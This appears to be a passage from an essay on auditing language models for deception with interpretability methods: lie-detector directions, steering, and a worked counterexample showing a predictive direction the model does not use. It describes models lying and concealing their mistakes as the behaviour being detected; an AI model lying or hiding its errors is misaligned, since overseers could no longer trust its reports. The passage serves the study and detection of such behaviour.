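A latent can pass all these tests even if the model has no concept that matches the word "deception". A lie involves both knowing that a statement is false and being disposed to say it anyway, and a model might represent these separately. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) built a detector by adding two directions, one for knowledge and one for the persona the model is playing. The sum ranked lies better than a probe at the same depth did on all four models tested, although both were near chance on one. Used alone, one version of the persona direction flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", whether true or false. The knowledge direction alone separated lies from identically worded honest replies on only three models, one of them narrowly.

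In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider whether models use some distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They point out that an idealised network's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so most of these properties have no description. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that trained models use any of them. Their more useful point for an auditor is that researchers can locate a representation, change it and measure its effects without knowing what it means. An auditor can therefore identify a signal by its layer and direction, and treat "deception" as the name of the behaviour the signal predicts.

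Steering can't establish what the signal represents in the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) point out that successful steering shows that a latent matters causally but not that the dictionary is canonical. They also argue that attributing effects to individual latents is unjustified without a canonical dictionary. That is too strong when the claim is only about the intervention, because if adding a direction makes a model lie more often, it does so no matter which dictionary supplied the direction.

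Even so, the model may not normally use that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose a model's activations have a component $u$ that tracks lying but has no effect on the output, and a component $v$ that controls the output but is normally zero. The pair $(u, v)$ is $(1, 0)$ for a lie and $(-1, 0)$ for an honest answer. A researcher takes the direction halfway between $u$ and $v$ and replaces the honest answer's value along it with the lie's value. The honest answer's activations become $(0, 1)$, which makes $v$ active and changes the output. The direction therefore predicts lying and can be used to change the output, even though the model does not use it to lie.

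An auditor can avoid this mistake by reporting only the prediction and the effect of the intervention. A positive finding might read: "On held-out transcripts, this direction at layer 20 predicts whether the model conceals a mistake, with an AUROC of 0.90. Suppressing it halves the rate of concealment, and suppressing random directions of the same size has no effect." A second auditor can test both statements on the same model without training a dictionary.
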